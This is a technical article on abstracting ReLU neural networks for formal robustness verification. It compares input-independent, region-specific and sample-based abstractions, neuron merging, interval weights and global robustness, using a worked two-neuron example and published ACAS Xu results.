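# Input-specific and input-independent abstraction of neural networks for robustness checking

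## Background: robustness queries and smaller networks that stand in for larger ones

In the formal verification of neural networks, abstraction means replacing a trained network with a simpler one, usually with fewer neurons, so that a proof about the simpler network also holds for the original. Engineers already used abstraction to verify software and hardware, leaving out details that don't affect the property being checked. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, credit Pulina and Tacchella with first proposing it for neural networks in 2010. The property checked is most often robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as slightly darker pixels in a photograph, don't change the network's answer. Engineers can build an abstraction from the network's weights alone or fit it to particular inputs, and this choice determines which inputs the resulting proofs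 cover.

### Networks and robustness queries

A feedforward neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values in the preceding layer by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most work on abstraction assumes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into 0. A ReLU neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. If vᵢ stands for the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ for the weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ for its biases, then a hidden layer computes

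vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

and the output layer does the same without the ReLU. N(x) denotes the output of network N on input x. A classifier has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output.

A local robustness query asks whether every input within a given distance of one input gets the same label. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as an inequality. Let x* be the input, k its label and ε the distance. The network is robust at x* if

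N(x)ₖ − N(x)ⱼ ≥ 0 for every label j and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

Distance is most often measured as the largest change to any single coordinate. The inputs within distance ε of an image then form a box, in which each pixel can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. There are too many of these inputs to test one by one. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

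Verification tools usually check whether a property can be violated. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) writes a query as a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, where Q describes the bad outcome. The tool searches for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. If there is none, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If there is one, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample. The paper assumes a single output y and a bad outcome of the form y > c, which loses little generality. For a classifier with correct label k, one can add a neuron ReLU(N(x)ⱼ − N(x)ₖ) for each wrong label j, sum these neurons, and check whether the sum can exceed 0.

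A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2)
b = ReLU(x1 − 0.5·x2)
y = a + b

The query is "y ≤ 0.3 on region R", where R is the box of inputs within ε = 0.1 of (0.5, 0.9) in each coordinate, so x1 is in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 is in [0.8, 1.0]. At (0.5, 0.9), y equals 0.05. This is a local robustness query if outputs up to 0.3 mean one label and larger outputs mean another.

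The query holds. On R, the difference x1 − x2 is at most 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a is always 0. The expression x1 − 0.5·x2 ranges from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so b takes every value from 0 to 0.2. The true range of y on R is therefore [0, 0.2], and its maximum is 0.1 below the threshold. Outside R, the inequality can fail. For example, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both hidden neurons equal 1 and y is 2.

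### Why exact checking is costly

The hand calculation was easy because neuron a never switched on. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once every neuron's state is known, the whole network is a linear function, which standard linear programming handles quickly. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLU neurons can force a solver through 2ⁿ linear sub-problems, one for each combination of states. The example network has four sub-problems, of which R eliminates two. Katz and colleagues tested their own solver on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU neurons. The solver put off splitting into cases for as long as possible and could often ignore most of the neurons. This allowed it to prove several properties of these networks, when earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden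 layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Robustness queries remain hard in the worst case, however well a solver is engineered. Katz and colleagues argued that the satisfiability form of the query is NP-complete by encoding formulas of propositional logic as networks. An algorithm that was fast on every network would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their paper also includes a corollary that is more useful for abstraction. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, the query takes only polynomial time, whatever the number of inputs. The exponential running time comes from the number of neurons, which abstraction reduces.

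Later results show that exact verification can remain hard even when the network is narrow or small random noise is added to its parameters. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the positive form, "the output is acceptable for every input in the set", is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no exact method has polynomial expected running time for every starting network after Gaussian noise of size 2⁻¹¹ is added to every weight and bias. The hardness therefore does not depend only on contrived weights that a little noise would spoil. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

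In practice, how hard a query is to decide depends largely on the instance. The annual competition of verification tools gives each query a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place. This tool quickly computes bounds on the output over the whole input region. If the bounds are too loose to decide the query, it splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each part again, a scheme known as branch and bound. Any abstraction method now has to compete with such tools running directly on the original network.

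### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier may return "true", "false" or "unknown" for a property. In Szász and colleagues' definitions of the two standard criteria, a verifier is sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property is true. A sound but incomplete verifier fails only by returning "unknown". The scoring at VNN-COMP 2026 heavily penalizes unsound answers. A correct result earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing.

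Soundness is relative to a mathematical model of the network, which in nearly all of this literature is a function on real numbers. Computers use rounded numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision with downward rounding, for instance, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in particular computing environments, and every verifier they tested missed it. Abstraction cannot fix this, because the proof that connects the abstract network to the original also treats both as functions on real numbers.

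That connecting proof usually rests on over-approximation. Elboher and colleagues construct the abstract network N̄ so that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If N̄ stays at or below 0.3 on R, so does N. This one-sided bound helps with queries of the form y ≤ c but not y ≥ c. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, use a two-sided version tied to a set of inputs. The outputs they compute for the reduced network over that set include all outputs of the original, so if none of them is unsafe, no output of the original is unsafe either. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of such a network whose biases are intervals instead of single numbers. The width of the intervals accounts for the error that merging neurons introduces.

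Over-approximation is sound by construction, but it gives up completeness. Suppose that some over-approximation of the example network outputs 0.35 at a point of R. A verifier working on the abstract network will report a counterexample. The original network N outputs at most 0.2 at the same point, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it violates the property on the abstract network but not on N. Checking this takes one evaluation of N. If the point had violated the property on N as well, the query would have been settled as false. A spurious counterexample leaves the query undecided, and the usual response is to make the abstraction more exact, often using the counterexample to help find where it is too coarse.

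### Abstraction and compression

Developers often shrink networks to save memory and computing time rather than to prove anything about them. Pruning deletes weights or neurons that seem to matter little, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Developers usually test the result by its accuracy on held-out examples. Some of these methods closely resemble abstraction. One variant in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) records the activations of all neurons on a dataset, groups neurons that behave alike and merges each group, which is close to what Ashok and colleagues do to verify networks. However, the evaluation uses test accuracy on MNIST, and high accuracy on test images does not bound the error on any other image.

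In the running example, deleting neuron a and keeping y′ = b gives a smaller network that never exceeds 1 on the full square of inputs. It therefore satisfies the property "y ≤ 1.5 everywhere", while the original reaches 2 and violates it. Ladner and Althoff say pruning and similar techniques are unusable for verification because they lack formal error bounds. Ashok and colleagues distinguish abstraction from compression by the mapping between original and abstract neurons, which compression techniques do not supply and which allows a claim about one network to carry over to the other. The transfer also needs an inequality such as N(x) ≤ N̄(x), or a limit on how far each original neuron can differ from the neuron that represents it.

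### Interval and linear bounds

Verifiers also simplify networks internally, and several abstraction methods use the same techniques. The simplest is interval propagation, which starts from the range of each input and computes a lower and upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses it to train networks that are easy to verify. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses the upper end of each range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative, and the lower bound does the reverse. On R this gives a = 0, b in [0, 0.2] and y in [0, 0.2], which is exact in this case. The intervals can be very loose on networks that were not trained to keep them tight, because the calculation ignores that neurons share inputs. Singh and colleagues give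 an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] and the neurons ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). Each neuron can reach 2, so interval propagation gives their sum an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 2, because the neurons cannot both reach 2 on the same input.

DeepPoly, the system that Singh and colleagues built, keeps part of this shared dependence by bounding neurons with linear expressions. Suppose the weighted sum z entering a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, meaning that it stays in one case over the whole region, and its output is exactly z or exactly 0. Otherwise it is unstable, and DeepPoly encloses its output between two straight lines:

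λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

DeepPoly chooses whichever λ leaves the smaller area between the lines. To bound a later neuron, it writes that neuron in terms of the preceding layer and replaces each neuron there with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It repeats this layer by layer, moving backwards, until only the network's inputs remain. In the two-neuron example, the upper lines are 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1. Their sum is x1 + 2 because x2 cancels, so the upper bound is 3 instead of 4.

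*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that linear bounds are typically tighter than intervals. They can still be looser on individual neurons. For b on R, l = −0.1 and u = 0.2, so DeepPoly takes λ = 1 and obtains −0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.2. The upper bound is exact and proves the query, but the lower bound is looser than the 0 that plain intervals give. Errors also accumulate with depth, and the survey puts the practical limit of such methods at roughly ten layers. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), from the line of work behind α,β-CROWN, describes the same two-line enclosure with any λ from 0 to 1, which a tool can tune by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

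These calculations are also called abstraction, which causes some confusion. Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, in *A review of abstraction methods towards verifying neural networks*, distinguish abstracting activation functions from reducing model size, and DeepPoly does the former. It keeps every neuron of the original network and produces inequalities that hold on one region of inputs. It produces no smaller network to store or pass to a different verifier, whereas Elboher and colleagues pass their abstract network to an existing verifier, Marabou. The bounds can still help build a smaller network. Ladner and Althoff compute a range for each neuron over the chosen input set and merge the neurons whose ranges are close together.

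## Choosing which inputs the abstraction must cover

A neuron's range depends on which inputs are allowed, so merging neurons with similar ranges gives a network that can replace the original only on those inputs. Other constructions give a guarantee for every input, or only for a list of examples. The robustness question should determine the choice, because a proof about the abstract network applies to the original only on inputs the guarantee covers.

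### All inputs, one region or a set of samples

An input-independent abstraction comes from the weights alone, and its guarantee holds for every input the network accepts. In the running example, x1 − 0.5·x2 is at least x1 − x2 whenever x2 ≥ 0. Hence a ≤ b, and

N(x) = a + b ≤ 2b for every x in the square of inputs.

The network N̄ = 2b has one hidden neuron instead of two and bounds the original from above everywhere in the square. However, it reaches 0.4 on R, above the threshold of 0.3, so the bound is too loose to prove the query even though the query is true.

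The inequality N(x) ≤ N̄(x) can fail when an input is negative. At (0, −1), outside the square, the original network outputs 1.5 and N̄ outputs only 1. Elboher and colleagues state the inequality for every x, but their worked example relies on the values entering the merged layer being non-negative. ReLU outputs always meet this condition, but the network's own inputs may be negative, which matters for the first hidden layer. If an input has a known lower limit, subtracting that limit makes it non-negative, and adjusting the biases to compensate leaves the function unchanged.

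A region-specific abstraction covers every input in one stated set. Deleting neuron a was unsound over the whole square, but it is exact on R because a is always 0 there. The remaining network, y′ = b, has a maximum of 0.2 on R, which proves the query. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* states the general guarantee that, for every x in the input set P, the abstract network's output interval contains N(x). This guarantee covers any subset of P but no inputs outside P, so an abstraction built for changes of up to 0.1 around an image is also guaranteed for changes of up to 0.05, but not for changes of up to 0.2.

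The region can keep some pixels fixed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for a subset of input features that, when held fixed, keeps the label the same while the other features vary within a given radius. Each of its abstract networks is specific to one image, one subset and one radius.

A sample-based abstraction covers a finite list of inputs. On the samples (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0), neurons a and b both output 0 and 0.7, respectively. Keeping a to represent both neurons gives the network 2a, which matches the original on these samples. At (0.6, 0.8), a corner of R, 2a outputs 0 but the original outputs 0.2. A verifier working on 2a would therefore wrongly conclude that y ≤ 0.1 on R.

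Ashok and colleagues prove that merging neurons with identical activations on a sample set X leaves the outputs on X unchanged. If the activations are only similar, a second theorem bounds the output error on X. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, replace a neuron with a weighted combination of others, and their error bound also holds only for the sampled inputs. They also tested new images on an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, after removing 30% of its neurons. A neuron's error was typically small, but some neurons had larger errors on some test images than on any training image.

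Ashok and colleagues extend their bound to perturbed samples by adding the product of all the weight matrices and the perturbation δ. As printed, this term is too small, because positive and negative weights can cancel. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the product of the weight matrices is 1 − 1 = 0, yet y rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when x does. Using the absolute value of every weight fixes this but makes the term grow quickly with depth. They also transfer DeepPoly proofs from the abstract network to the original, which works when the merged neurons are close enough together.

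### Why "semantic" and "syntactic" only partly match

Chau and colleagues call an abstraction syntactic if it compares neurons by their weights, and semantic if it compares their activation values on a set of sample inputs. They write that syntactic methods can give guarantees for any input, while semantic methods rely on later inputs resembling the samples. For the methods they compare, this distinction roughly matches the one between input-independent and sample-based abstraction.

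Region-specific abstraction is hard to classify as semantic or syntactic. Ladner and Althoff merge neurons by their behaviour, as semantic methods do, but they determine that behaviour from bounds that hold for every input in the region instead of from recorded activations.

A syntactic method can also have an error bound that depends on the input. Prabhakar's bisimulation method, which Chau and colleagues implemented for comparison, merges neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ by at most δ. Its error bound depends on the size of the input, ‖x‖, so a single bound can cover all inputs only if the inputs are bounded. That bound is calculated from the largest ‖x‖.

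Conversely, a method can use samples and still keep a guarantee for every input. In one variant, Elboher and colleagues test the property on sample points after each merge and stop merging when a sample violates it. The samples affect how small the network becomes, but the inequality N(x) ≤ N̄(x) doesn't depend on them. An abstraction covers the inputs for which its theorem holds, whatever data the program used to build it.

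### Dependence on the property

An abstraction that doesn't depend on the input region can still depend on the output property. Elboher and colleagues' method sorts neurons partly by whether increasing their value raises or lowers the single output y, and merges only neurons that have the same effect. For a classifier, y is the sum of the neurons added to compare the correct label with the wrong ones. The sorting starts from this sum, so changing which outputs are compared can change which neurons the method merges.

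Chau and colleagues write that the method is limited to networks with one output, that any other network needs the property "baked into" it, and that the abstraction then can't be reused for any other property. They left the method out of their experiments partly for this reason.

The paper by Elboher and colleagues supports much of this criticism. The added neurons become part of the network before any merging starts. But the last part goes too far. If merging continues as far as the rules allow, neither the input condition P nor the threshold c affects the weights of N̄. In the running example, the same network 2b proves both "y ≤ 0.5 on R" and "y ≤ 2 on the whole square". For a classifier of ten digits, the robustness property depends on the correct label but not on the image. Ten abstract networks would therefore be enough, one for each label, covering all images with that label and every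 distance ε. A property of the form y ≥ c needs another network, built from −y.

Ashok and colleagues also object that the method grows exponentially with the number of outputs. This would be true if each neuron had to be split according to its effect on every output separately. The encoding with added neurons avoids this growth because it leaves only one output. Elboher and colleagues prove that the sorting step then multiplies the number of hidden neurons by at most four.

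An abstraction can also be input-specific but reusable across properties. The algorithm in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* builds its first abstract network from the original network and the input set P, without using the output property Q. That network is tied to P, but it can be used to check any output property over that region. Input independence and reusability across properties are therefore separate features, and a user who plans to run many queries has to check for both.

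### From one image to an operating region

A local robustness query about one image requires an abstraction that covers the box around that image. A region-specific abstraction covers exactly that box. An input-independent abstraction covers more than necessary but is still sound. Elboher and colleagues used theirs on 900 local robustness queries, for 20 input points on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

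Checking robustness on a test set of images means checking a box of inputs around each image. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the share of its inputs that a complete method certifies, which means solving one problem per input. A sample-based abstraction built from the same images closely matches the original network at the centre of each box, but the query covers the whole box.

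*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) verifies boxes in batches and individually examines those that appear not to be robust. A region-specific abstraction could cover a batch too, but a single box around two very different images also contains everything between them, and the wider ranges make the bounds looser.

An operating region is a larger set on which one requirement must hold. Under one ACAS Xu property, for example, the network must advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away. A region-specific abstraction can cover the whole set, but wide ranges again make it less precise. An input-independent abstraction does not require choosing the region in advance.

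### Global robustness

Certifying a network's local robustness on a test set doesn't certify it on other images, because local robustness cannot generalize to unseen inputs, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. Global robustness instead covers every pair of nearby inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy the obvious definition, which requires any two inputs within distance ε to get the same label, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

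Their definitions therefore leave out uncertain predictions. The confidence of a prediction is the largest value after softmax, a function that turns the outputs into numbers that add up to 1. For a threshold τ, the asymmetric version requires

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then x and x′ get the same label.

The symmetric version also requires conf(x′) > τ before it compares the labels. For example, a small change might turn a picture that the network labels "dog" with 95% confidence into one that it labels "cat" with 60% confidence. With τ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version therefore suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person.

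For numerical outputs, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition without confidence, in which inputs in a box Ω that differ by at most ε must have outputs that differ by at most δ. With this definition, the running example shows why an abstraction fitted to one region cannot settle the global question. With ε = 0.1, the example's output can change by at most 0.15 between two points of R, but it can change by 0.35 over the whole square, for instance between (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0). The region-specific network y′ = b gives 0.15 in both cases, which is correct only on R.

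If many small regions cover the square, two nearby inputs can lie on different sides of a border, so the regions must overlap enough that each such pair falls within at least one region. If the range of each input dimension has to be divided, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Covering all inputs isn't enough by itself either. Bounding the difference N(x) − N(x′) from above requires an upper bound on N(x) and a lower bound on N(x′). On the square, 2a ≤ N ≤ 2b, so the difference is at most 2b(x) − 2a(x′). At x = x′ = (1, 1) this gives 1, although the true difference is 0. The two bounds are sound, but they don't account for the inputs being close together.

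TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues built, keeps track of this. It passes two sets of inputs through the original network in step, together with a third set that bounds their difference. Each set is a zonotope, meaning a centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the two copies start as

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2
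x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3.

The shared term e1 moves both copies together, and the separate terms e2 and e3 let them differ by at most 0.1. After the last layer, linear programs check whether the two copies could receive different labels with enough confidence. If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the range of one e term in half and checks each half. The halves overlap so that no pair at the border is missed.

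Athavale and colleagues limited each query to two hours. With ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for a particle-physics network of 80 ReLU neurons in 0.7 seconds at τ = 0.9, but timed out at τ = 0.8. Checking an ACAS Xu network of 300 neurons took 182 seconds at τ = 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7. Checking a network of 500 neurons that recognizes human activities from 561 sensor values took only 1.4 seconds at τ = 0.6; training it with a penalty on large weights may have helped. The earlier technique in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), the first automated one for confidence-based global robustness, had been tested on networks of at most 15 ReLU neurons.

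In these experiments, a "global" proof may cover only part of the input space. The activity network's proof covers its full normalized range, but the ACAS Xu proof covers a smaller box in which, for example, the fourth input lies between 0.45 and 0.5. Fukuda and colleagues handle networks of up to 9,518 neurons, and on the largest they solved 50 of 156 problems with ten minutes for each. But Ω there is a box around one image in which each pixel can change by at most 12/256. Their result covers all pairs of inputs inside one small region, so its coverage is closer to that of a local query than to that of TwoSafe's proof for the activity network.

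| Question | Coverage needed | Usable construction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the smaller network agree with the original on these images? | The listed images | Sample-based, with its error bound |
| Is the network robust around one image? | Every input within ε of the image | Region-specific, or input-independent for the same output property |
| What share of a test set is robust? | A separate region around each image | One region-specific network per image or batch, or input-independent networks for each label; sample-based only if the proof can be transferred to the original |
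| Does a requirement hold throughout an operating region? | Every input in that region | Input-independent, or region-specific for the whole region |
| Is the network globally robust? | Every pair of nearby inputs in the full domain | A method that bounds differences between two runs, such as TwoSafe on the original network; upper and lower abstractions are sound but can be very loose |

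## Building an abstraction from the weights alone

In an input-independent abstraction, each merge has to be justified using only the weights. Elboher and colleagues sort the neurons by their effect on the output and merge them so that the output can only increase. Other methods replace single weights with ranges, or allow the output to rise or fall and bound the error.

### Splitting neurons into four classes

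Once the query has a single output y, the method rewrites the network so that every hidden neuron has a known effect on y. It first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that keep all its incoming weights, so both have the same value as the original. The "pos" copy keeps only the positive outgoing weights, and the "neg" copy keeps only the negative ones.

The method then works backwards from the output, labeling each neuron "inc" if raising its value raises y and "dec" if raising its value lowers y. The output neuron is inc by definition. A pos neuron that feeds only inc neurons is inc, and one that feeds only dec neurons is dec. These labels are reversed for neg neurons. If a copy feeds both inc and dec neurons, the method splits it again, so that one new copy keeps the outgoing weights to inc neurons and the other keeps those to dec neurons.

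Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 to neuron p, 1 to q and −3 to r, where p and r are inc and q is dec. Splitting the neuron gives three copies. The weight 2 goes to a pos copy that is inc, the weight 1 to a pos copy that is dec, and the weight −3 to a neg copy that is dec. Each copy has the same value as the original neuron, and together they keep all its outgoing weights, so the network still computes the same function.

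Splitting can enlarge the hidden layers fourfold. An ACAS Xu network grows from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200, so merging has to remove more than three quarters of these to make the network smaller than the original.

### Merging within a class

Two neurons in the same hidden layer can be merged if they share both labels. For each neuron in the preceding layer, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights if the pair is inc and the smaller if it is dec. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the original outgoing weights. Elboher and colleagues leave out biases to simplify the presentation, but a bias is a weight on a constant input of 1, so the same rule applies.

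In the running example, a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − 0.5·x2) each feed y with weight 1. Both are therefore pos and inc, and neither needs splitting. The larger weight on x1 is 1, the larger weight on x2 is −0.5, and the outgoing weights add up to 2. The result is 2b, the upper bound from the previous section:

N̄(x) = 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5·x2).

At (0.9, 0.1), the abstract network outputs 1.7, close to the original network's 1.65. Its maximum on R is 0.4, at (0.6, 0.8). This point is a spurious counterexample to y ≤ 0.3, because the original network outputs only 0.2 there.

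The overestimate is N̄ − N = b − a, which is at most 0.5·x2 for non-negative inputs. It is therefore small near x2 = 0 but can be large on R, where x2 is at least 0.8. On R, a is always 0, and merging effectively replaces it with a second copy of b.

### Why the bound holds, and for which inputs

Suppose the method merges two inc neurons u and v into t. If the values entering the layer are non-negative, t's larger incoming weights give it a larger weighted sum. ReLU preserves the order, so t is at least as large as both u and v. Adding the outgoing weights of u and v has the same effect as raising both neurons to the value of t, which cannot lower y because both are inc. For dec neurons, the smaller incoming weights make t at most as large as either original neuron, and lowering a dec neuron cannot lower y either. The same argument applies to every later merge, so N(x) ≤ N̄(x) holds after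 any number of merges. The order of the merges doesn't matter, because the weights depend only on the final grouping.

This argument uses the inc and dec labels but not pos and neg, so the published rule is stricter than its proof requires. A pos neuron and a neg neuron could merge safely as long as both are inc or both are dec, and two copies of each neuron would be enough instead of four.

The argument fails for negative network inputs, because multiplying a negative value by a larger weight gives a smaller product. Shifting the inputs helps only if they have a known lower limit. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, give a solution that needs no limit. They add a layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x, and the next layer recovers x as the difference between the two. Merging a and b after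 this step gives

N̄(x) = 2·ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − 0.5·ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2)).

For non-negative inputs this is the same function as before. At (0, −1), the simpler network gave 1, which is below the original's 1.5. The new network gives 2, and the bound now holds everywhere. The extra layer has two ReLU neurons for each input, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. Leaving the first hidden layer unmerged makes the extra layer unnecessary, because all later layers receive only non-negative ReLU outputs.

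### How far to merge

Elboher and colleagues compare two ways of building the initial abstract network. One is abstraction to saturation, which merges neurons until no two in the same layer share both labels. This leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, or at most 24 across the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network. The resulting network is usually coarse, and refinement then restores neurons as needed.

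Indicator-guided abstraction stops merging neurons when a sample point violates the property. The samples depend on the query because they must all satisfy its input condition P, and the method picks them either at random or by a coverage criterion. To choose the next merge, it finds the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights for each pair of neurons with matching labels, then merges the pair for which this difference is smallest. For example, if three neurons with matching labels have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), the largest differences are 3 for the first and second, 1 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third, so the method merges the first and third.

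Because the samples come from P, queries about different images can produce different abstract networks, although each one is still sound for every input. A user who wants one abstract network for many images should therefore use saturation or sample from the whole input domain.

The indicator-guided algorithm also has a flaw as printed. It tests the samples before each merge and returns the network as soon as a test fails, without undoing the merge that caused the failure. In the running example, with (0.6, 0.8) as a sample, it merges a and b and returns a network that outputs 0.4 at that point, so the first verification attempt is certain to produce a spurious counterexample. Undoing the last merge would prevent this.

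In the experiments, abstraction to saturation was almost always faster. Elboher and colleagues suggest that Marabou, the verifier they used, solves queries on very coarse networks so quickly that the extra rounds of refinement add little time. The flaw may also have put the indicator-guided version at a disadvantage, if the software follows the printed algorithm.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

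Elboher and colleagues then compared Marabou alone with Marabou plus abstraction to saturation, with a limit of 20 hours per query. They used 90 queries that covered two properties for each ACAS Xu network, as well as the 900 robustness queries, with ε = 0.1. Each original network has 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs.

| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
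| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Median time, with abstraction | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved, and they count only solving time, not the time spent building the abstract networks. Elboher and colleagues say that searching for pairs to merge took negligible time in comparison.

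Abstraction clearly helped on the property queries, even though the final networks were on average 24% larger than the originals. Splitting had enlarged the networks, and refinement had undone many of the merges. Elboher and colleagues presume that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. The number of neurons alone therefore does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. In a separate comparison of the two starting methods, the final networks after abstraction to saturation had 268.8 neurons on average, 13% fewer than the originals.

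On the robustness queries, the share removed was 66% and the typical query was hundreds of times faster. However, abstraction left 95 queries unsolved, compared with 7 for Marabou alone, and it solved none that Marabou alone could not. The queries were fairly easy. Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which the network's best-scoring advisory was far ahead of the runner-up, and checked only whether the runner-up could overtake it. A full local robustness query would have to rule out the other three advisories as well.

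*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2023) extends this method by also changing the property, which reduces the number of refinement steps. The extended method computes a minimum amount d by which the abstract network's output N̄ exceeds the original output N wherever the query applies. Proving N̄ ≤ c + d is then enough to prove N ≤ c. This wouldn't help in the running example, where d is 0 because both networks output 0 at some points of R, such as (0.4, 0.9).

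### Interval weights

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) avoids the four classes by using intervals as the abstract network's weights, which makes it an interval neural network. Its output on an input is the set of all results one can get by picking a number from each interval and computing the output as usual. The method can merge any neurons in the same hidden layer, so it doesn't have to enlarge the network first. It also bounds the output from above and below and works with several outputs at once.

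The interval between two merged neurons runs from the smallest to the largest original weight between their groups, multiplied by the number of neurons in the group that sends the values. In the running example, merging a and b gives

h = ReLU(x1 + w·x2), with w in [−1, −0.5], and y = 2h.

The factor 2 is necessary because h replaces two neurons that both contributed to y. The true output at (0.9, 0.1) is 1.65. The abstract output lies between 1.6 and 1.7, but would lie between 0.8 and 0.85 without the factor.

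Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the output set always contains the true output by letting each abstract neuron take the average value of the neurons it replaces. At (0.9, 0.1), a is 0.8 and b is 0.85, so their average is 0.825. Choosing w = −0.75 gives h this value, and doubling it gives 1.65, which equals a + b. When the outgoing weights differ, the average still works if the neurons' values are non-negative, because some weight in the enlarged interval then produces the same total.

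On R, the interval network gives outputs from 0 to 0.4. Its upper limit is the same as that of Elboher and colleagues' network, so the query fails again. But the interval network could also be used for a query of the form y ≥ c, whereas their network would have to be rebuilt from −y.

An ordinary verifier can't handle interval weights, so Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU neuron has a variable that must be 0 or 1. The interval weights add no variables, because the constraints use only the two ends of each interval.

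Manino and colleagues write that interval networks, like Elboher and colleagues' method, can't handle negative inputs. This is true of the translation, which multiplies each value by the lower end of an interval to get the smallest contribution. For a negative value, the upper end gives the smallest contribution. The soundness theorem doesn't need non-negative network inputs, because the input neurons stay unmerged and each weight can take any value in its interval.

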